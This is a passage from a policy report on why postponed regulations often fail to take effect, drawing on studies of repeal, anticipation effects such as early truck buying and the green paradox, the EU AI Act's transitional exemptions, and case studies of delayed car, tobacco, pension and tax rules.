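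A policy can also last because its results are hard to undo, regardless of who supports it. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, give the example of President Trump's border wall. His successor paused construction, but the barrier already built is still standing. *Persistent unilateral action* argues that a president acting alone can also make a policy last by strengthening the groups that want it, which later softens the opposition. A pending AI threshold usually has neither advantage. Nothing has been built or paid out under it, so little would remain if a government cancelled it.

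### What studies of repeal have found

Most of the statistical work uses survival analysis. This method estimates the risk that a law or order will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how that risk varies with circumstances such as a change in the party in power.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, their study found that a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of dying or "mutating" into something else in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about 60 to 66% of programmes would last ten years intact, which seems to contradict the old saying that government programmes are immortal.

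Outright repeal of a major law is rarer. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) presents Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead's dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals come in bursts, when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. LegBranch reports that they become more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed the law, and less likely as the House and Senate move further apart. Tsebelis's theory would predict the second finding.

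Ragusa adds that unified control of government is only a weak predictor of repeal, and that repeal is most likely in the ten years after a law passes. He and Birkhead also compared five kinds of bill over a 60-year period and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. They found little sign that Congress repeals laws to fix defective ones. If the same is true of AI, some suspicion is warranted when a party that always opposed a safety rule claims that new evidence has made it unnecessary.

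Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why some significant US laws keep their original form and others change soon after passage. They argue that this depends partly on conditions at enactment, including divided party control and disagreement between the House and the Senate. According to Lowande and Poznansky, Maltzman and Shipan also expect complex laws to change more often, because legislators were unsure of the effects when they passed them. Most AI laws are complex in this sense. But the rate of amendment does not measure how often laws fail, because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it.

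Executive orders, by which US presidents direct the government without a new law, should be the easiest to undo. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that disagreement between presidents helps explain which orders are revoked. When Lowande and Poznansky re-ran the study with corrected data, that result held up best. Several other results changed direction depending on the control variables used. They also found that a single order, signed by President Reagan in 1986, accounted for about 23% of revocations in the original data, and that most of the orders it revoked were already obsolete.

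Their own study covers nearly 6,500 orders up to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. An order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Orders whose results are hard to reverse, such as those transferring land or property, were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked. Surprisingly, most revocations came from a president of the signer's own party, and in 29% of cases from the signer.

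A simpler count suggests an even lower risk of reversal. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee found that later presidents had reversed only 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Truman to Obama, or 12%. Presidents reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year after a change of party and 7.1 without one. They suggest that this is because most orders are routine, and that the few that set real policy do get reversed repeatedly. Rules on government secrecy, for example, changed direction under Carter, Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. The overall average therefore probably understates the risk to a contested order on AI.

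None of these studies isolates laws whose duties have not yet begun. They measure time from when a law passes or a president signs an order, so they treat a programme that has paid benefits for four years the same as a duty that has yet to take effect after four years. If policy feedback theory is right, the duty that has yet to take effect is more likely to be reversed. Scheffler's cases fit that idea, but they come from one unusually contested law, and nobody seems to have measured the difference across many laws. The studies of formal repeal and revocation also miss rules that remain law while a government postpones them or stops enforcing them. All the evidence is American, which limits how far it applies to the EU.

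### The arithmetic of survival

Small yearly risks add up over a long delay. If a rule faces a risk r of reversal each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)^n. If r is 5%, 95% of such rules survive one year, 90% survive two and 77% survive five.

Elections make some years much riskier for a rule than others. Suppose the risk is 25% in a year when party control changes and 5% in each of the other four years. The rule's chance of surviving all five years is then 0.95⁴ × 0.75, or about 61%, compared with about 77% if control doesn't change. If lawmakers think a change of control within the five years is as likely as not, they should expect about 69% of such rules to survive.

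| Delay before the rule applies | No change of party control | One year with a change of control |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 90% | 71% |
| Five years | 77% | 61% |

On these numbers, a two-year delay that includes a change of control is riskier than a five-year delay without one. The 25% is only an illustration. In the executive-order data, a president from the other party raised the risk by much less, from a baseline of about 11% over a whole term. A rule the opposition has promised to abolish, though, could face a risk well above 25%.

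The calculation wrongly treats all rules as equally fragile. If half of them face a yearly risk of 1% and the other half 9%, the average is 5%. After ten years most of the fragile rules have gone, and the average risk among the survivors falls to about 3.4%, even though no individual rule has become safer. Some of the evidence that laws are most vulnerable in their first decade may therefore reflect fragile laws disappearing early. Keeping a fragile AI rule in place for ten years would not necessarily make it more durable.

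### Legal routes of reversal, from easiest to hardest

The yearly risk depends partly on what a new government would have to do to remove the rule. The ranking below is a judgement based on how many people must agree and how long they need.

| Route | Who must agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Not enforcing the rule | The enforcing authority | Lawsuits, where the law allows them |
| Revoking an executive order | The president | Almost none |
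| Leaving a treaty | Usually the national government; in US practice, the president | A notice period |
| Withdrawing or delaying an agency rule | The agency | Public consultation and court review |
| Congressional Review Act | Both houses of Congress and the president | Works only on recent rules |
| Amending an EU regulation | The Commission, the Parliament and most member states | Three institutions must negotiate a text |
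| Amending a US statute | The House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president | The Senate's 60-vote hurdle |

A government can decline to enforce a law without formally changing it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the ban was due. The day after it took effect, the new president ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he later extended the pause several times. American courts seldom force an agency to act against an offender, although companies may still worry that a later government will punish them for past breaches.

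A president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office simply by signing another, which is how Executive Order 14110 ended.

Treaties are less durable than they look. The Paris climate agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for three years after it came into force, and then required a year's notice. These rules delayed the United States' exit but did not prevent it from leaving in 2020. The United States rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in January 2025. Even so, a notice period can be useful if an election falls within it.

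An agency that wants to withdraw one of its own rules must usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that would satisfy a court. In 1977 the US transport department required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. The Reagan administration postponed the requirement by a year, then rescinded it before any manufacturer had to comply. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the department had not justified rescinding it. A new version began to phase in with 1987 models, five years late. Courts have also required the same procedure for delaying a rule, so agencies cannot easily avoid it by postponing a rule instead of withdrawing it.

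The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel an agency rule by simple majority in both houses, without the Senate's usual 60 votes, if the president agrees. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law permits it. Congress must act within a limited number of working days of receiving the rule, but if the session ends too soon after that, the next Congress gets a fresh period. Rules from an outgoing administration's last months are therefore the most exposed. Congress used the Act in 2025 to block California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars.

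Amending an EU regulation normally starts with a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament must then approve it, and so must a qualified majority of governments in the Council, which usually means at least 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. No single national election can secure both the proposal and the approvals. Yet the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules took only about eight months from proposal to adoption, because all three institutions wanted a delay.

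A US statute is harder still to change in most years. Opponents can block a bill in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate, and one party rarely has that many seats. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, which is how Congress cut the clean-energy credits, but Congress normally could not use one to change a safety duty that has little effect on federal spending or revenue.

A successor who wants to escape a predecessor's law will look for the easiest way to do it. The TikTok ban was a statute, so only Congress could repeal it, and Congress never did. The ban still went unenforced, because its penalties depended on a Justice Department that took orders from the president.

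## What companies do while a rule is pending

Companies that expect a new rule can prepare to comply, wait to see whether the rule survives, rush to do what it will restrict before it takes effect, or lobby for a delay. A large company may do several of these at once.

Companies make a rule more likely to be kept when they prepare for it and less likely when they wait. They can also bring about a delay directly by lobbying. But a delay helps every company in the industry, including those that didn't pay for the lobbying, so each would rather let others pay. Trade associations get around this by splitting the cost among their members.

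The effect of rushing is harder to predict. A company that has stocked up on exempt products has less to fear from the rule and may not fight it as hard. But those products stay in use for years, so the rule achieves less at first. Sales also often slump after the deadline, which gives opponents something to complain about. A rush also suggests that companies expect the rule to take effect on time, since few would spend money to beat a deadline they expected to move.

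### Trucks bought ahead of a deadline

Economists call these early reactions anticipation effects. To measure one, they have to estimate what companies would have done without the pending rule.

Some American truck buyers bought early when the US Environmental Protection Agency was about to tighten pollution standards for new heavy trucks in 2007. The standards made new trucks more expensive but let older ones stay on the road. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly sales from 1991 to 2015 to predict normal demand from the oil price, the size of the economy and the time of year. Actual sales were several thousand trucks a month above the prediction just before the standards took effect, and about as far below it just after. The published version (2018) estimates that buyers brought forward 31,164 purchases, causing up to $118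 million of environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 a truck. In the study's model, early buying also pushes the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road sooner, which offsets some of the harm.

Other estimates differ widely. NADA, an American dealers' association, puts early purchases in 2005 and 2006 at 104,077, more than three times as many, followed by a drop of 149,272 over the next two years. The recession that began in late 2007 presumably explains part of that drop. NADA blamed the standards for swings in employment and some business failures, so the rush to buy early became an argument against further rules. The consultancy ERM (2022) found no effect on truck-making jobs around four standards between 2004 and 2014. Both findings could be right, because a factory may keep its workers through a short slump in sales. For an earlier standard, Lam and Bausell (2007)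 found truck production was 20–23% higher in the six months before the deadline.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing standards in, or giving credits for early compliance, because buyers rush to avoid a sudden jump in cost.

### Trees cut before the woodpeckers came

Some rules start to bind when a particular event occurs rather than on a set date. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage an endangered animal's habitat on their land. If the animal lives on neighboring land, the owner can still cut down the trees that might attract it.

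*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners in North Carolina cut timber early to avoid the Act's restrictions. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests there in old pines, and protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. The study followed 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990 and counted the colonies near each one. It estimated that owners had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, after controlling for timber value and growing conditions. The association was weaker, and not statistically significant, when the study counted only colonies within five miles.

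Lueck and Michael calculate that the gap of seven percentage points meant owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of mature pine. In ideal conditions, that land could have supported 25 to 76 colonies, compared with the government's recovery goal of about 500 for a population. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that owners near the birds were more inclined to cut.

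The effect may not have lasted. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. In 1992 the wildlife agency drafted guidelines that roughly halved the old pine an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 it began promising no further restrictions to owners who protected the birds they already had. These changes gave owners less reason to cut, which may explain the difference.

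A proposal alone can start a rush. When North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

An AI developer can similarly avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping training just short of it. Lawmakers may have wanted that, if smaller models are safer. Capability thresholds are more worrying because they can tempt a company not to test for a dangerous ability, so that it never finds it.

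### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008) that climate policy could cause a rush on a much larger scale. Owners of fossil fuels would respond to the threat of future restrictions by extracting faster, which would speed up global warming. He called this the green paradox.

The argument depends on an oil owner's choice between selling now and later. Suppose a barrel would fetch $60 today or $66 in two years, and money in the bank earns 4% a year. The later sale is worth about $61 in today's money, so the owner waits. If the government then announces a policy that will cut the later price to $55, the owner sells now. When many owners do the same, today's price falls and people burn more oil.

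Sinn (2015) explains in *Introductory Comment—The Green Paradox* that owners speed up extraction in response to a climate policy only if the present value of its cost to them grows over time. A tax that took $10 from the price today and $10.82 in two years would reduce the present value of both choices by $10, so the owner in the example would still wait. A tax that fell more heavily on early sales would encourage owners to extract more slowly. The paradox therefore applies to policies that start gently and become stricter, as most scheduled thresholds do.

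Sinn thought the paradox explained why fossil fuel prices had not risen since the 1980s. He also pointed to Germany, which had less than 2% of the world's lignite but 17% of production, and attributed this to mine owners' fear of the Green Party. These are weak tests because many other things affect prices and mining. Sinn acknowledged that there had been very little empirical research.

A better test came from the Acid Rain Program, a US law signed in November 1990 that capped sulphur dioxide emissions from the dirtiest coal-fired power plants starting in January 1995. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2014, studied coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. To separate the law's effect from other changes in the coal market, it compared the plants facing the 1995 cap with other plants in the same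 states, most of which already had to meet federal limits.

Coal on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract, was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in the three years before, which fits Sinn's theory. But the plants facing the cap did not buy significantly more coal overall. Many had long-term contracts and could not easily take advantage of the lower price. Those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 14% relative to the other capped plants.

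On the spot market, plants that the cap would cover bought cleaner coal, although the theory also predicts that they would burn dirtier coal while they could, since its price fell most. The pending rule seems to have made mine owners hurry to sell while many of their customers prepared to comply.

More recent evidence is more favorable to Sinn. In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) used a betting market on whether Congress would pass the Waxman-Markey climate bill in 2009–10. When the odds of passage rose, oil futures fell, and contracts for later delivery fell most. Norman and Schlenker calculate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%. Because the bill never passed, this estimate from price movements couldn't be checked against actual consumption.

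The evidence that prices react to expected restrictions is good overall. Whether people then use more fuel depends on how freely buyers can change their plans and on the limits to production that Sprinz and Tørstad noted.

### Article 111 and the reward for launching early

The AI Act gives companies a reason to act early, similar to the one truck buyers have. Article 111, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption does not cover the Act's bans.

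The postponement gave providers of hiring or credit-scoring software until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before, to put a system on the market and keep it outside the rules. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the deadline is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the exemption applies to a type and model of system. A company can therefore apparently keep selling an unchanged system to new customers after the deadline. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note on the original proposal, called this a significant departure from how hardware is treated.

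Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" in an interview with Soares. He warned that it would encourage companies to rush the riskiest systems to market, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to do this to avoid compliance costs. Laura Caroli's warning about hiring systems was similar.

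These were predictions, made in April 2026, and none of the three named a product that a company had launched early. A rush would also be harder to measure than in the truck market. Researchers would need a regular count of new high-risk systems and an estimate of how many would have appeared anyway.

The rush may be smaller than the critics fear, because an exemption may not last long. Legal 500 warns that a significant design change after the deadline would bring a system under the rules, and AI companies update their products often, whereas a truck can run for years without a redesign. But a provider might put off a worthwhile improvement to keep its exemption. US pollution standards from the 1970s similarly applied only to new power stations, so owners kept old boilers running longer, and Congress eventually had to regulate those boilers through the Acid Rain Program.

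Other parts of Article 111 set separate deadlines for existing systems. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. General-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027, and generative AI systems released before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial. Launching early under these provisions delays compliance by a few years at most, so companies have much less to gain from rushing.

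### Companies that had already prepared

Public reactions to the new dates were mostly positive. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* quoted a security company's regional director who thought the changes removed "genuine friction", and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported relief among banks. Companies that had spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 had less reason to welcome the new dates, though it is hard to say how many there were.

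The direct loss to companies that complied early may be modest. If a company pays for compliance 16 months too early and could have earned 5% a year on the money, it loses about 7% of the sum. The competitive loss could be larger, because rivals can now sell similar products without that expense until December 2027, and perhaps for much longer under Article 111. The company's own existing product is also exempt, so the company may have paid for work the law will not require until the next redesign.

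One delay may also affect how companies treat the next deadline. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension because the new dates are fixed, although the August 2026 deadline was also fixed before it was delayed.

### Stockpiling chips

Export controls on AI chips have produced something closer to a rush to buy before the rules tighten. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter US controls. Only about $1 billion of that was for delivery the same year. In October, before most of the chips could be delivered, the United States extended its controls to the A800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. This put much of the remaining order in doubt.

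Sales of chipmaking equipment followed a similar pattern. As new Dutch licensing rules approached in 2023, China's share of machine sales at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing equipment, rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third. ASML attributed the rise largely to older Chinese orders, which it could fill because other customers had postponed theirs. How much of the rise was stockpiling cannot be determined from sales figures alone.

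### Would a compute cap cause a rush of training runs?

Suppose a government announces that in two years it will cap the training of any model at 10^27 operations. Developers might start as many large runs as possible before the deadline, which would make the cap counterproductive at first.

Sinn's argument about oil does not apply directly to computing time. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, so an owner always has future sales to bring forward. Developers cannot save computing time, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost, so they already have good reason to keep their chips busy. They could still move chips to large training runs from experiments or from serving customers, but they would give up valuable work each time.

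The truck example fits better, because a finished model can be useful for years. The benefit of training early would depend largely on whether the cap covered only training or also the use of models trained earlier. If old models stayed legal, a developer that finished a very large one before the cap took effect would have a model its rivals could no longer build. Better training methods would reduce that advantage by letting rivals match the model with smaller training runs.

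Chip supply limits how far developers could go. By Heim and Koessler's conversion, a run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 A100 chips a year at their rated speed, or 200,000 chips six months. A developer would need fewer of the newer chips, but would still need buildings and electricity for them, and the Chinese orders of 2023 show that buyers with money cannot always get chips by a deadline. A longer notice period would loosen this limit, so it could make the rush larger.

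Whether a developer rushes a training run before a cap takes effect also depends on the cost and on how likely it thinks enforcement is. If rushing costs an extra $200 million, and missing the chance would cost $800 million if the cap were enforced, rushing pays only if the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is above 25%. If a government has a poor record of keeping its deadlines, developers would probably rush less, but they would also prepare less for the rule.

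A compute cap would therefore probably cause some rush to train models before it took effect, mainly among the few developers that already had enough chips. The rush would be largest if the government announced the cap years ahead, everyone believed it would take effect, and older models stayed exempt permanently.

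## Phase-outs in other sectors that were postponed or cancelled

Governments set end dates for products and benefits long before anyone regulated AI, and some of those dates held. This section covers only rules that failed or look likely to fail, so it cannot be used to estimate how often phase-outs fail. It does show who undid the rules, how close the start date was and whether the reasons were sound.

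| Rule | Adopted | Due to begin | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's first electric car quotas | 1990 | 1998 | Early quotas dropped in 1996, the rest diluted later |
| US "Cadillac tax" on health plans | 2010 | 2018 | Postponed twice, repealed in 2019 |
| Canada's higher pension age | 2012 | 2023 | Cancelled in 2016 |
| Britain's end to new petrol and diesel cars | Announced 2020 | 2030 | Moved to 2035 in 2023, later moved back |
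| California's 2035 car rule | 2022 | First quota 2026 | Blocked by Congress in 2025 |
| New Zealand's birth-year tobacco ban | 2022 | 2027 | Repealed in 2024 |
| EU's 2035 limit on car emissions | 2023 | 2035 | Weaker target under negotiation |
| EU deforestation regulation | 2023 | End of 2024 | Postponed by a year in 2024 and again in 2025 |

### The EU's 2035 limit on car emissions

In March 2023 the EU adopted a rule requiring carbon dioxide emissions from new cars and vans to be 100% below their 2021 level from 2035, which gave carmakers almost twelve years' notice. The rule limits emissions without prescribing a technology, but a car that burns petrol cannot meet that limit.

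According to the European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *‘Fit for 55’: Council adopts regulation on CO2 emissions for new cars*, a manufacturer owes €95 for each gram per kilometre above its target, for every vehicle it registers. From 2035, a petrol car that emits 110 grams per kilometre would therefore cost its maker about €10,450 in penalties, and buyers would presumably end up paying much of that.

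The law never had solid support. Parliament passed it by 340 votes to 279 (European Parliament, *Fit for 55*). Germany then delayed the governments' final vote for a month, until the Commission agreed to allow for e-fuels, synthetic fuels made with electricity. Italy abstained (Mangin, *EU Council finally adopts Interinstitutional Agreement on end of combustion engines*), and only Poland voted against (S&P Global, *EU approves law banning sales of new petrol, diesel cars from 2035*, 2023). In statements published by the Council of the European Union (2023), Poland complained that citizens would bear the cost, and another government asked for a "rigorous and credible review" of the targets in 2026. The law already provided for that review, so opponents of the target knew when they could reopen it.

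In 2025 the European Parliament voted 458 to 101 to let carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027 instead of meeting a target each year (European Parliament, *CO2 emissions*). That December, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would lower the 2035 emissions cut from 100% to 90%. Carmakers would have to offset the remaining 10% with credits, of which up to 7 points could come from using low-carbon steel made in the EU and up to 3 from renewable fuels.

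A 90% cut could still allow more than a tenth of new cars to have combustion engines. The 2021 baseline is about 110 grams per kilometre, so the cut leaves an average of about 11. If all other new cars were electric, one in ten could be a petrol car emitting 110 grams, or more than a quarter could be plug-in hybrids with official emissions of 40 grams.

A plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure depends on how much of its driving regulators assume is on battery power. A stricter assumption was due to apply from 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for models that can travel at least 80 kilometres on electricity (Potter, 2026, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The postponement would let a carmaker sell more of these hybrids under the same emissions target.

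The 2035 negotiations have since moved further from the original rule. Massimiliano Salini, who leads on the file in Parliament and belongs to its largest group, the centre-right EPP, wants combustion cars to remain on sale without compensation obligations (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*). His colleague Peter Liese told a committee that the ban must be "abolished", according to Argus Media. *Verbrenner-Aus* (2026) reports that Germany and France agreed in October to support a 90% cut without any duty to offset the rest. Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 in November for a lower figure of 87.5%, with steel credits worth up to another 7.5 points.

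Ireland, which chairs the governments' negotiations, proposed a 90% target in early December and hoped ambassadors would reach agreement on 9 December, according to Business Standard's *EU countries move closer to deal on new emissions rules for cars*. The full Parliament was due to vote that month. The 100% target was still the law on 5 December 2026, but none of the texts under negotiation kept it.

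Supporters of the change point to weak demand and Chinese competition. Most industry respondents to the Commission's consultation called the 2035 target unattainable because electric cars were selling more slowly than expected. The sector employs about three million people directly and indirectly, and Ford has just announced that it will stop building passenger cars in Germany in 2028, partly blaming regulation. T&E, which campaigns for cleaner transport, replies in *EU 2035 reversal* (2025) that giving combustion engines more time will divert investment from electric cars while Chinese makers pull further ahead.

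The demand argument has weakened since the Commission made it. Battery cars made up about 17% of new EU car sales in 2025. In August 2026 the Observatory's preliminary figures put their share at 26.3% in the twelve countries that had reported. Those countries may not be typical, but if sales were driving the policy, one would expect the proposals to have become at least slightly stricter during 2026.

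New information therefore explains only part of the reversal. The Commission had all the sales data when it wrote its impact assessment, and its preferred option kept the 100% target while giving carmakers more ways to meet it, but the politicians then chose 90%. Parliament had moved to the right in the 2024 election, which is political reversal, but the Commission president who proposed the weaker target had also proposed the original one in 2021. Her case looks more like time inconsistency, because European carmakers had not prepared enough and holding them to the plan had become expensive.

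### Britain's moving date

Boris Johnson's Conservative government announced in November 2020 that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2030, with some hybrids allowed until 2035. Drivers would face higher purchase prices at first, and carmakers would have to replace most of their range within ten years.

In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, another Conservative prime minister, moved the date from 2030 to 2035. He could do this in a speech because no law contained the date. He argued that families should not have to bear the upfront cost and that the charging network needed more time. Ford's British arm, which had invested on the basis of the earlier date, objected. Sunak had been finance minister when the government chose 2030, and his party had just kept a parliamentary seat by campaigning against a charge on older cars in London. Time inconsistency fits this case better than a change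 of government, although the approaching election probably mattered too.

The same government went ahead with the zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate, which sets legally binding sales quotas. The quotas started at 22% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2024 and rise to 80% in 2030 (Primary Ignition, *DfT consultation puts the 2030 ZEV target at 80%*, 2026). Sunak's speech did not change them, so carmakers had less freedom than the headlines suggested.

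Labour won the 2024 election and restored the 2030 date, which Sunak had postponed while keeping the quotas. In April 2025 it confirmed that date for cars without any hybrid system, but it also loosened the quota rules by cutting the fine for each car short of the quota from £15,000 to £12,000 and giving manufacturers more ways to comply.

The quotas are now in doubt as well. The government opened a review on 14 August 2026 and had announced no result by late November, according to Primary Ignition's *Octopus Energy puts lost EV savings at £29bn by 2035* (2026). According to press reports, the business secretary wanted a 2030 quota of 50%, the transport secretary about 60% and the energy secretary the full 80%. Auto Express' *UK hits EV sales targets!* (2026) mentions rumours of 40%. Ministers deny having decided anything and describe their commitment to all-electric sales by 2035 as "unwavering".

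Carmakers have a case against this year's 33% quota, since electric cars took 27.1% of sales in the first eleven months, even with discounts that the industry calls unsustainable. November was the exception, at 34.3%. The Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, disagrees with the carmakers. Its chair, Topping (2026), argues in *Nigel Topping CMG to the Rt Hon Heidi Alexander MP* that growth is running ahead of what the mandate requires. The disagreement is probably due to the mandate's flexibilities. In 2024, electric cars were 19.8% of registrations against a 22% quota, but the figure rose to 24.5% once manufacturers had used the permitted credits.

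Companies that relied on the schedule would lose money if the target were cut. ChargeUK, which represents electric-car charging companies, says a cut would put £1.7bn of infrastructure at risk. Octopus Energy estimates that a 50% target would cost drivers up to £29bn in lost savings by 2035, but it supplies electricity and leases electric cars, so it has an obvious commercial interest in the estimate.

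The schedule also makes cutting the quota more tempting, because the hardest part is approaching. The quota rises by 5 points in 2027 and then by 14 points in each of the following three years. If Labour cuts the 2030 figure, it will weaken a policy it campaigned to strengthen two years earlier.

### California's electric car quotas, twice

California's air regulator adopted the first large electric car mandate in September 1990, eight months after General Motors showed an electric prototype. The seven largest carmakers in the state had to make 2% of their new cars emission-free in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, or pay $5,000 for each car they fell short.

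In March 1996, less than two years before the first quota, the regulator dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. It did this under its own rule-making powers, and the governor's party had not changed. In return, carmakers agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a trial and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide.

The regulator had a good reason for its decision, because an expert panel had visited battery developers and concluded that advanced batteries would not be commercially ready before about 2000. New information explains more in this case than in any other here. But oil and car companies had also campaigned hard against the quotas, and batteries might have improved sooner if more carmakers had expected to need them.

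The 10% quota for 2003 was also weakened. Carmakers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the regulator rewrote it in 2003 so that hybrids and very clean petrol cars could satisfy most of it. Battery cars did not reach 10% of California's new car sales until about 2022.

That August the regulator tried again with a quota that started at 35% for model year 2026 and rose to 100% in 2035. Eleven other states adopted the rule. California needs federal permission to set its own car standards, and the Biden administration granted it in December 2024, a month before leaving office.

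Congress cancelled the permission in May 2025 under the Congressional Review Act. President Trump signed the resolution in June, and California sued the same day. The Senate's rules adviser and the government's auditor had both concluded that the Act did not cover such permissions. California's government still wanted the rule, so the reversal came from opponents who had taken power in the federal government. They argued that one state should not decide what the whole country can buy. They also pointed out that electric cars made up only about a quarter of California's sales, while the rule required 35% for model year 2026.

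*Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026) reported in September that a court in Washington, DC, had ruled for California in a dispute with federal regulators over the state's clean-air standards. Congress has not withdrawn its 2025 resolution, so any revival of the 2035 rule still depends on the courts.

### New Zealand's birth-year tobacco ban

In December 2022 New Zealand's Parliament permanently banned the sale of tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later. The ban would have taken practical effect in January 2027, when the oldest of that group turned 18. The law would also have cut the number of tobacco retailers from about 6,000 to 600 and required very low nicotine levels in cigarettes. Tobacco companies and shopkeepers would have lost sales, and the state would have lost tax revenue.

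Labour lost the election of October 2023. The new three-party coalition repealed the measures in February 2024, three months after taking office and nearly three years before the birth-year ban was due. New Zealand's Parliament has only one chamber, so an ordinary majority was enough. The government used an urgent procedure that skipped public hearings.

The coalition argued that the law would feed a black market, that the few remaining shops would attract robbers, and that smoking was already falling quickly. The finance minister acknowledged that the extra tobacco tax would help pay for tax cuts. Little of this was new information, and the coalition parties had already opposed the law in 2022, so the change of government explains the repeal almost completely.

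The people the ban was meant to protect were 13 or younger when it passed, so they could not vote, and many would not have welcomed it anyway.

### Canada's pension age

In 2012, Canada's Conservative government legislated to raise the age for Old Age Security, the basic state pension, from 65 to 67. The increase was due to start in April 2023 and finish in 2029. It exempted everyone who was then 54 or older, so only younger workers would have to wait longer for their pensions. The change would have saved the government more than C$10 billion a year by 2030.

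The Liberals promised in the 2015 election campaign to cancel the increase. They won a majority and cancelled it through an ordinary budget law in 2016, seven years before it would have affected anyone, and the age is still 65.

Their case was stronger than opponents of popular spending usually admit. Poorer people rely most on the pension, and many have done physical work that is hard to continue until 67. Parliament's budget officer had also found in 2012 that the country could afford the programme without the change. That finding came out before the law passed, so it was not new information, and the cancellation counts as a political reversal. It was easier because the savings lay far in the future and had no obvious beneficiary. In 2017 the Liberal government's economic advisers suggested reconsidering a higher pension age, but ministers left the age unchanged.

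Canadians had eleven years' notice, which gave them plenty of time to adjust their savings. But an election fell within that period, so the opposition could promise to restore the benefits long before the government had begun to depend on the money it would save by cutting them.

### The Cadillac tax

Congress passed the Cadillac tax in 2010 to discourage employers from offering very expensive health plans. Starting in 2018, insurers and employers would pay a 40% tax on the part of a plan's cost above $10,200 for one person or $27,500 for a family. Most economists expected workers to ultimately bear the cost through less generous insurance.

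An earlier version of the bill would have introduced the tax in 2013, but Democrats moved the start date to 2018 as a concession after trade unions objected. President Obama would therefore leave office before the tax began, even if he won a second term.

President Obama himself signed the first delay in December 2015, as part of a large spending bill passed by a Republican Congress. President Trump signed the second in January 2018 and the repeal in December 2019. The repeal was estimated to reduce federal revenue by $197 billion over ten years.

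Opponents argued that a plan can be expensive because its members are older, sicker or live where hospitals charge more, and that taxing it punishes them for bad luck. That is a fair criticism of the design, but Congress knew about these differences in 2010 and could have adjusted the limits. Since both parties backed repeal, it most closely fits Strotz's account of time inconsistency, in which people give costs more weight as they approach. Lobbying added to the pressure.

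### The EU's deforestation regulation

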